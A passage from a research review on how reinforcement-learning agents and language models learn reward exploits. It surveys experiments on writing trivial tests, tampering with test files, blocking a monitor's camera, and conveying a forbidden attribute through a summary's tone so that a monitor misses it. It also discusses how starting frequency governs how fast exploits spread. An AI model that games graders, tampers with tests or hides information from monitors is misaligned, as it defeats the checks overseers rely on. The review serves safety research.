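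*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the gradient and many of its higher derivatives shrink exponentially with the length of such a chain. A gradient estimated from random attempts will usually be exactly zero. *MADE* (2021) explains that because the gradient is so small, plain policy gradient needs exponentially many updates on the chain, even with exact gradients.

However, a language model's options at each step are rarely equally likely. If it takes each of 20 steps with 90 percent probability, it completes the chain in about 12 percent of rollouts. If it takes the first step with 1 percent probability and each of the other 19 with 99 percent probability, it completes the chain in about 0.8 percent. A single unlikely step can matter more than the number of steps, so a long exploit may have a higher starting probability than a short one.

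Practice on shorter chains also helps. *TorsionNet* (2020) analyses an agent that explores at random but works through locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. The number of attempts it needs grows roughly with the cube of the final length, so a 20-step lock takes about 16,000 attempts instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Easy loopholes in a training run might prepare a model for harder ones in the same way, and experiments on transfer between exploits test this.

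Small rewards can also lead a learner away from the chain. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a lock that random choices open with probability $10^{-100}$. Half the time, a wrong turn earns a reward of 0.1, and a learner that collects it can no longer earn the main reward in that attempt. Partial credit for honest work could similarly protect against a long exploit, because a model that abandons a half-working program to tamper with the tests loses that credit whenever the tampering fails.

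### When a distant reward counts for less

Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is thirty steps away is worth

$$10 \times 0.9^{30} \approx 0.42$$

now. An agent that could instead earn 1 immediately by honest work would do so, although the exploit pays ten times as much. The two options are about equal when the exploit takes 22 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the distant reward is worth 7.4, and the agent should prefer the exploit.

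Discounting, unlike the combination lock, changes which behaviour is best as well as how long it takes to learn. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that knew the thirty-step exploit perfectly would still choose the honest work.

Discounting is probably not why language models miss long exploits. GRPO applies the same advantage to the first token as to the last, with no discount. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) likewise connects training language models on automatically checked answers with the undiscounted case. In that setting a late reward keeps its full value, but the training algorithm has to determine which steps produced it.

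### One reward for a long rollout

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the basic policy-gradient estimate as

$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $b$ is the value it is compared with. The same number multiplies every term in the sum, including the terms for irrelevant steps.

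In a simple model, a rollout has one decisive choice and 1,000 irrelevant ones, each between two equally likely options, and every push is the same size. After $N$ rewarded rollouts, the decisive choice has received $N$ pushes in the same direction. The pushes on each irrelevant choice mostly cancel, leaving a net push of about $\sqrt{N}$. Over all 1,000 irrelevant choices, the combined size of this noise is about $\sqrt{1000N}$, so the useful part of the update outweighs it only after about 1,000 rewarded rollouts. An exploit that succeeds once in a thousand rollouts would need about a million rollouts to be rewarded that many times.

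The model can still learn despite the noise, because the update points in the right direction on average. But the noise forces researchers to use larger batches or smaller learning rates, and it makes repeated runs differ more. An exploit's relevant length is shorter than its token count, because a language model usually has only one likely next token. The credit given to some irrelevant steps never cancels out, however. If the model always reads the same file before it tampers, training reinforces reading the file, whether or not the exploit needs it.

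According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), credit assignment becomes harder as rollouts grow more complex. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Levine, 2026) proposes using a model to estimate how promising a rollout is at each token. The model is also given several other rollouts and their rewards, and its estimates became more accurate as the number of rollouts increased. The resulting token-by-token advantages made the policy improve faster. If the reward comes from a flawed grader, such estimates predict what that grader will accept, so they should also speed up the learning of long exploits.

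### Changing how far credit reaches

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether learning a multi-step exploit depends on crediting earlier steps for later rewards. Ordinary training reinforces a step for its own reward and for the rewards that come after it. The paper's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward. An overseer can add a reward for actions that look useful for the future, so the model still learns to prepare for later steps. In both experiments with language models, the two methods used exactly the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward also reinforced the steps before it.

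In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem in one step and code to pass them in the next. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. The exploit was to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the coding reward, so under ordinary training the main reward for writing the tests came from the coding step.

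After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. By about step 500, it was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then returned the input unchanged. Because of a penalty of 0.002 per character, this earned 0.016 more reward than calling the sorting function. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests the model had not written.

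Both models tried multi-step exploits during training, so a failure to sample them does not explain the difference. But the starting model was atypical. The experimenters had told it to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well to show improvement, and they believe this instruction changed what it explored.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained with MONA averaged roughly 0.4 and the ordinarily trained model averaged more,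 with the monitor's penalties below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced that model's reward but hardly affected the MONA model's.

Some of the best evidence on starting probability comes from a mistake in one run. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the model received extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still learned the hidden code, a two-step exploit, and did not mention nationality. They think the starting model was already unlikely to mention nationality, so it hardly ever sampled that strategy, even though it was simpler and would have received more reward.

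In the ordinary runs, the model first learned the step that could earn reward alone, which fits the lock model. To measure coordination between the two steps, the experimenters gave the model's summaries to an untrained copy and let that copy decide. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the exploit needed only the first step, slanting the summary enough to sway any reader. Later, the trained model did better than the copy because it had also learned to read its own code.

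The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes, where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn 2. The experimenters could compute the best behaviour for any planning horizon by working backward through the possible states, so starting probability and sampling luck did not affect the results. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, blocking the camera became more common. In a variant where blocking took up to three boxes, the harder the camera was to block, the further ahead the agent could look without learning the exploit.

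The experimenters also trained a neural network on this task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Exploit rate | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the network started out using the exploit every time. MONA removed it in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. A policy can therefore sample an exploit constantly, receive full proxy reward for it and still unlearn it, if the steps that set up the exploit get no credit for the later reward.

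These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the PPO runs, it came from a policy already known to do the task as intended. When Heath replaced that policy with trained classifiers, the best run showed no exploiting but only 11.9 percent intended behaviour. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to exploit anything. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The exploit returned, because slanting the summary now earned a higher score within a single step. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

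Crediting actions with rewards that come much later does not guarantee that a policy learns a long exploit. The same team built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by agreeing who would win each round at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, some hidden in their bids, and earned more when they did. But the coordination never became stable, and they went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did. The team suspects the learning set-up was responsible, because both agents were changing at once and the episodes were much longer.

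### An outer loop can restore long-term credit

Researchers had already found that short-sighted training is fragile. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can raise their future scores by changing the data they will later receive. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with ample capacity and experience.

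One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agent's discount factor is zero, which means that only the current round's reward counts, so it should always defect. Cooperation is harmless here, but it stands for any long-term strategy that the designers want to keep the agent from learning.

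Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always defected. Large populations of them often cooperated when trained with *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own updates still did not account for the next round, but the outer loop compared learners after the benefits of cooperation had arrived, and kept those that cooperated.

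This happened even when the outer loop acted after every round. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a good score when scores are compared. The same correlation affected Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time despite a discount factor of zero.

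Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another, brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings. In a simulated news recommender, however, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further, and rotation did not prevent this.

This implies that any process that selects between policies can assign credit for reward exploits. If a team trains several models short-sightedly and keeps the one with the highest total proxy reward, that choice acts as a weak outer training loop. It selects for multi-step exploits that some of the models already have, even if no single update would have strengthened them.

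### Would a trained model tamper with its own reward?

The longest exploits that theorists discuss end with the agent changing the reward process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses what an optimal agent would do, using the example of an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but two squares on the grid control how much reward each type of object earns. To collect the most reward, the agent sets both rewards to +1 and then gathers rocks as well as diamonds.

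They claim only that an agent that maximizes observed reward may have tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning a useful step toward something else, if it can tamper and doing so would raise its reward. Their causal diagrams can rule out such a goal but cannot prove that one exists. They also expect the issue to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on it. The argument covers the best policy for a given reward process, but not whether training would find that policy.

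Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and does not necessarily make an agent seek reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing and collecting rubbish. The robot might later learn what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any habit of pressing it. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy typically require the agent to keep trying every action, which real systems do not do. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

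The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns what an optimal agent would do and the other concerns what an agent learns from its experience in training. In Camera Dropbox, planning backward over all states finds the exploit of blocking the camera without ever having tried it, as the optimal-agent argument implies. PPO has to find the exploit by chance before it learns to use it in most episodes, as the learning-history argument implies. Turner's argument gives no reason to expect a policy to avoid tampering once it has tried it and been rewarded. The argument also concerns agents that pursue reward for its own sake, so ordinary exploits such as hard-coding a test's answers do not refute it.

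A third position is that a language model can arrive at tampering by reasoning. It may infer that a program will check its work, figure out what the program accepts, and decide to change the program, even though no earlier reward strengthened that action. Some of this argument's premises have stronger evidence than others.

The model must have learned about graders before reinforcement learning begins. This is plausible because pretraining text includes test files, scoring scripts and discussions of reinforcement learning. The robot in the learning-history argument started without this information.

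The model must also be able to apply this knowledge to the grader it faces, which models often fail to do. For example, EleutherAI's fine-tuned models missed most of the unfamiliar exploits even when asked to look for them.

A model must also be inclined to use its knowledge and ability, as the gap between those models showed when they were not given the request. Reasoning can also lead a model away from tampering, for example if earlier training taught it to respect the task. Khalifa and colleagues found that o4-mini cheated unprompted, but this does not settle the dispute, because that model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded similar edits.

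The last premise is that training strengthens a general habit of reasoning about what will pass the grader, as well as the particular edit that was rewarded. If so, the model should also tamper in ways that never earned it reward, but if training strengthens only the edit, the tampering should be limited to that loophole. Experiments that offer several types of exploit can test which of these happens.

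If all the premises hold, a model that writes "edit the test file" in its reasoning has already made the only unlikely decision, and the remaining steps follow from the plan with high probability. Its chance of completing the exploit is then close to its chance of writing the plan, however many steps the plan contains. A researcher could check this by measuring how often the same starting model completes long and one-step exploits, with and without room to reason. Reasoning should raise the completion rate much more for the long exploits.

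## The order in which trained agents acquired skills and exploits

In theory, agents should learn an exploit early if their ordinary behaviour already comes close to it, and late or never if it takes a long run of unlikely steps. Studies of learning order test this only roughly, because most tracked intended skills or came across an exploit by accident. The older studies trained agents in games and simulators, usually from random parameters. Recent ones train language models, which start with far more knowledge.

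### Exploits close to random play

OpenAI's agent needed no prior knowledge to learn its exploit in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. It circled through three targets in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. Each target gives points as soon as the boat hits it, so an agent can learn the loop one target at a time. The boat crashed into others and caught fire, yet the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI suggests that an agent trained to imitate people would have completed the course, since nearly all people try to finish the race. The company does not name its learning algorithm, but the immediate rewards probably mattered more than the algorithm.

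The timing of rewards can also determine which exploit an agent learns. Dharna and colleagues collected accounts from two of the researchers who trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. Agents rewarded for damaging enemy units let the enemies' shields regenerate and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off. Without this intermediate reward, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently. Leaving the area is a much simpler way to win than coordinating several units, so the agents were likely to find it even without intermediate rewards.

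Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a much stranger exploit in the Atari game Q\*bert using an *evolution strategy*, which randomly varies a network's parameters instead of its actions. In each iteration, the method makes 798 copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and scores it on one game. The next network is a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

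In one of three runs, the network finished the first level and then jumped between platforms in a seemingly random way. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The network triggered this bug in only 8 of 30 test games but still averaged 263,242 points across all 30. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. At a checkpoint no more than a fifth of the way through training, no run averaged above 8,000, so even the run that found the exploit did so fairly late.

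This type of evolution strategy gives a single rare success a lot of influence. Under its weighting formula, the best of the 798 copies supplies about 8 percent of the next update, however unusual its behaviour. Unlike some reinforcement learning set-ups, the method also ranks copies by their total score, without discounting later points or capping individual rewards. A related evolution strategy that spreads its weights over all the copies did not find the bug in three runs, but the first method found it in only one of three, so this is weak evidence that the method made the difference.

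In other games, the same method learned an easy behaviour and failed to improve on it. Most runs on the submarine game Seaquest converged on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. The researchers believe this strategy is hard to escape because it scores far more than random play. An agent stuck in this way doesn't learn complicated exploits or good play.

### Hide-and-seek

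*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) provides the best record of learning order in a simulator. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among walls, with boxes and ramps they could move or lock in place. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects. The agents started from random parameters and trained with PPO. They always faced opponents of similar skill because both teams learned together.

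| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | about 25 million |
| Using ramps to jump into shelters | Seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | about 110 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | later still |

Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator. An agent can push itself along without touching the ground, so it can stand on a box, grip it, and ride it across the floor. Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the hiders' shelter.

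The flaw that made surfing possible existed from the first episode, but the seekers had little use for it while they could still move the ramps. Even after the hiders began locking the ramps away, surfing took about another 270 million episodes to appear. Surfing requires several steps in the right order, and the seeker gets no reward for any of them until it sees a hider. The researchers had expected ramp-locking to be the last strategy.

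Whether an agent learns a strategy depends on the training budget. The default batch contained 64,000 short segments of play. Halving it barely changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp-locking, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Agents also learned fewer strategies when the starting layouts were less varied. A researcher who had tried only small batches might have concluded that these agents could not learn to use or defend against ramps, let alone surf.

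An earlier version of the environment had a much simpler exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and backed away from the seekers forever. This always worked, so the hiders had no reason to build shelters and the seekers had no shelters to break into. The longer sequence of strategies appeared only after the researchers limited the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it.

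### An exploit that needed extra rewards

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied a task in the dungeon game NetHack with one very rare reward. The agent received a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels below the start. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Their method, Motif, added a reward based on a language model's preferences. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 compared pairs of game messages and chose the more promising one in each pair. The researchers trained a small network to turn these choices into a reward for each message, then trained an agent with PPO on the sum of that reward and the game's own. The agent completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of games, although Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40 percent.

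The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then appeared to the agent as random characters. If the agent stood near a monster without attacking and survived long enough, the monster would look like the Oracle, which was enough to pass the automated success check.

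Agents found this exploit only when trained on both the game's reward and Motif's extra reward. Motif's reward encouraged survival, fighting and exploration, which brought the agent to situations where hallucinating could earn reward. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the richer reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

The agent also learned the honest solution, going down through the dungeon to find the real Oracle, when the researchers reworded Llama's instructions without changing their meaning much. With the original wording, Motif also made progress on a version of the task where hallucinated Oracles did not count, though it succeeded less often. The loophole and the learning algorithm were the same under both wordings, so small differences in intermediate rewards can determine whether an agent learns a long exploit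 or an honest solution of similar difficulty.

### Minecraft and the value of a head start

Minecraft shows how much the starting model can matter. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents that controlled the game with a mouse and keyboard. Even an agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log. They put a naive random policy's chance of doing this at one in $2^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion.

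Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a network to infer a player's keypresses and mouse movements from video, using about 2,000 hours of recorded play. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online videos with actions, which the agent learned to imitate. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, receiving a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An "early-game" version had extra imitation training on videos of players starting a new world.

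| Starting model | Reward after reinforcement learning | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | almost none | occasional sticks, broken from leaves |
| Trained on video | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game version | 25 | a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

Before reinforcement learning, the early-game version made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many wooden planks as the original, although its extra imitation training had taught it no new behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the original still could not smelt iron, while the early-game version sometimes made a diamond pickaxe. When each item depends on the one before, modest differences in starting probability can compound into large differences in what the agent learns.

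Reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty. Without it, the early-game agent stalled after 100,000 episodes and got no further than early items such as crafting tables. The researchers think it forgot how to make wooden pickaxes while it was still learning to chop trees. By the same logic, a KL penalty could keep a rare exploit available until the agent can use it, though the penalty also limits how common the exploit can eventually become.

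The comparison between starting models also involved an exploit, which Dharna and colleagues call "ghost-crafting". If the agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being made. The agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the general video model learned this exploit, while the one that started from the early-game version did not, although both had the same reward and loophole. The researchers think the early-game agent's stronger crafting habits kept it from learning the exploit.

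This may have happened because the early-game agent tried the trick less often, or because its honest crafting earned more reward. A ghost item earns a reward once, but a real crafting table leads to tools and then to larger rewards. Cheating forfeits those later rewards, which is a bigger loss for an agent that already crafts reliably than for one that rarely gets that far.

The researchers have given two explanations for why the agent without early-game training stopped where it did. In their paper, they wrote that the agent learned to build furnaces but probably started with too low a probability of smelting iron. In the later account, they blamed ghost-crafting for its failure to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. In both explanations, how far the agent got depended on what the starting model already tended to do.

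### New skills or more frequent old ones?

Language models start reinforcement learning with many more skills than a Minecraft agent does. Researchers disagree about whether the training adds new skills or mostly makes models use existing ones more often. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 reflects how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k for a large $k$ shows how many it can solve at all.

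Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

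The starting models could solve hard problems by sound reasoning, not just by lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems each model had solved. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On a harder competition set, the starting model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

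They also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms. With every algorithm, pass@1 after training was still 43 to 44 points below the starting model's pass@256. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128, so it did not preserve rare solutions here, whereas it had preserved later skills in Minecraft. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

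*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to solve some synthetic programming problems that they had initially failed even in many attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training problems follow a suitable curriculum.

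These results conflict less than they seem to. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Training draws many more samples, so it can find and strengthen a solution that testing missed. The ordinary policy gradient also predicts a long plateau followed by a sudden rise for a rare behaviour. The falling pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw fits the theory too, because training shifts probability from rare solutions to common ones.

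The disagreement is over how often training reinforces rare solutions before they disappear. It seldom did so in the runs that Yue and colleagues studied. They leave open whether much longer training would change this, so their result describes training runs of 2025 and does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

### Which skills come first in Countdown

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed the order of learning within a single task, Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. They chose the puzzles so that every form of expression appeared about equally often, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces mostly simple sums.

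The table groups four-number solutions by how the last operation splits the numbers, and gives the share of answers of each form that were correct after training. In $(A-B)/(C-D)$, the last operation has two numbers on each side. In $A/(B-C/D)$, it has one on the left and three on the right.

| Last operation | Numbers on each side | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 2 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
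| Subtraction | 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Subtraction | 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Division | 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Division | 3 and 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Division | 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The models learned balanced forms first and had the most trouble with forms that put three numbers on the right, such as $A/(B-C/D)$. The researchers attribute this to the need to look ahead, since a model writing this expression has to commit to dividing $A$ before it has worked out what to divide by. The problem was clearest in the smallest model, and for subtraction it was absent in the largest. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task produced a different order, so the task alone does not determine which skills come first.

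The smallest model also wrote most five-number forms at least once long before it could use them reliably, although it had trained only on shorter puzzles. In another test, the researchers removed every puzzle that required the form $A/B+C$ or a longer form built on it. The model learned these forms anyway, starting with the short one. Before training, it could already write them but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle, so it mainly learned when to use them.

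The theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B showed a similar but weaker pattern. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35 percent of its fine-tuning examples and, after reinforcement learning, 29 percent of its output on the same problems. The comparison is indirect because it uses the fine-tuning examples in place of output from the model before reinforcement learning, which was not available to test.

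The Countdown runs also contained an exploit. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 even if it was wrong, and a correct expression earned another 0.9. Small models often learned to collect the formatting reward without solving the puzzle. GRPO's normalization can make this small reward as influential as a large one. In a group of eight wrong answers, four of them correctly formatted, the formatted ones get an advantage of about 0.94 and the others −0.94, the same as if formatting were worth 1 instead of 0.1.

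Larger groups made training more stable at first. Park and colleagues found that models needed harder and more varied puzzles to escape the formatting shortcut. This is a little surprising because honest success is rarer on harder puzzles, which in theory should make the shortcut more attractive. Variety may have mattered more than difficulty, because varied puzzles give the model more chances to find a form of expression it can already solve.

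### From honest skills to exploits

Exploits can be easier or harder to learn than honest skills. An honest solution usually solves one problem, while an exploit of the grader may work on all of them. In the experiments Yue and colleagues ran themselves, each training step used 128 of 2,000 problems, with eight attempts at each. A correct solution that appears once in a thousand attempts at a particular problem would come up about once in 2,000 steps. An exploit that appears at the same rate on every problem would come up about once per step, and each success would reinforce much the same behaviour.

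A limit on the honest skills an agent can learn therefore gives little assurance that it won't learn exploits. Testing before training can also miss an exploit that the agent will almost certainly try during training. If an exploit has a starting probability of one in 10,000 per sample, a test of 256 samples has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including it.

Honest skills have a different advantage, because pretraining text contains far more examples of people solving problems than of people cheating graders. Lyu and colleagues found known tricks in about 0.01 percent of a small model's answers, whereas the model Yue and colleagues trained solved 26 percent of its problems at the start of training. The models and tasks are not comparable, but a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that an exploit can be much rarer than an honest solution even when it is much shorter. By the time the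 exploit appears, honest solutions may already have raised the average reward.

Distillation can remove this disadvantage. In the study by Yue and colleagues, it gave models solutions that reinforcement learning had not. Khalifa and colleagues got the same result for an exploit by fine-tuning on examples of cheating.

The evidence on composition suggests that different exploits will appear at different stages of training. A model can learn the formatting shortcut in Countdown before it can do the arithmetic. Box surfing appeared only after the agents had learned to move objects, and the NetHack hallucination only after they had learned to survive. If so, a coding model would learn simple hard-coding early and exploits that require understanding the test system later, perhaps after training on honest tasks has taught it to run and edit tests.

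The look-ahead result is harder to apply to reward exploits. If it did apply, models would be slow to learn exploits in which an early step helps only if a complicated later step succeeds, such as altering the test inputs before the grader computes its answers. Returning fixed values for the visible tests requires much less planning. But Park and colleagues measured the form of the final expression, not the reasoning that came before it, and a model that plans an exploit in its reasoning may have worked out the difficult step before it acts.

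## Experiments that vary an exploit's starting frequency and the training setup

The most direct test of the growth laws is to plant an exploit and vary how often the starting model produces it, while keeping the rest of training the same. Prime Intellect came close to this in May 2026 with a single-word exploit, and found that starting frequency predicts how soon the exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues instead varied the training setup across 325 runs on coding problems, and found that starting frequency alone does not determine when an exploit takes over.

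### A secretly rewarded word

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on short writing tasks. Each response earned

$$R = (1-w)\,V + w\,H,$$

where $V$ is a visible score for following the prompt's instructions, $H$ is 1 if the response contains a secret word and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the weight on the secret part. The prompts never asked for the word. A program can detect a word without error and the grader rewards it every time, so the exploit's exposure equals its starting probability. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and the company puts the cost of reproducing the effect at under a dollar.

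The frequency experiment used a prompt for a story about an ancient forest, with no other requirements. Each of six runs rewarded a different word. One of them, "whisper", already appeared in 84 percent of stories before training. The table compares the number of steps the other five took to appear in half of all stories with the predictions of the three growth laws for a one-step exploit. The laws give only the ratios between these times, so each prediction is scaled from the 11 steps measured for "forgotten".

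| Word | Starting frequency | Measured steps to 50% | Ordinary gradient | GRPO, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 62 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 431 | 88 | 29 |

"Tuesday" was just short of half when its run ended, so it probably needed a few more steps. "Copper" started 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about 4 times as long. The $1/p_0$ law of the ordinary gradient predicts 20 times as long, the $\ln(1/p_0)$ law of the natural gradient predicts 2.3 times, and the $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ law for GRPO with large groups comes closest, at 5.7 times. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the average GRPO update as a natural-gradient flow, which fits "midnight" but predicts much too short a wait for the three rarer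 words.

The lowest frequencies are uncertain. All six published percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If so, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.9 percent. Even so, the two extreme laws fit badly. To take 45 steps, "copper" would have had to start at about 1.6 percent under the ordinary gradient or 0.004 percent under the natural gradient. Either frequency would make two appearances in 640 stories very unlikely.

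The words differed in how easily they fit the stories, as well as in frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, including "iron" by 20, as the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories. The model may have taken so long to learn "Tuesday" partly because it had to write a different kind of story.

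The early search phase, to which the company attributes the long waits at low frequencies, was probably short. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in a model with two possible responses, GRPO needs on average at least $1/(b\,p_0)$ visits to a prompt before its first useful update, where $b$ is the number of responses per visit. With 128 responses per step to a single prompt, this minimum is about 5 steps for "Tuesday" at its measured frequency. Most of the wait was therefore slow growth after the word had appeared. The company's figures also show the relationship between starting frequency and waiting time getting steeper below 1 percent, although the company describes it as flattening. Each halving of the starting frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 12 between "midnight" and "copper".

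Lyu and colleagues, who used AI judges and groups of eight rollouts, found an even steeper relationship. The onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales. In theory, this should happen with small groups, where a rare exploit seldom appears more than once. Group size might therefore explain part of the difference from the word experiment, though the tasks and exploits also differed.

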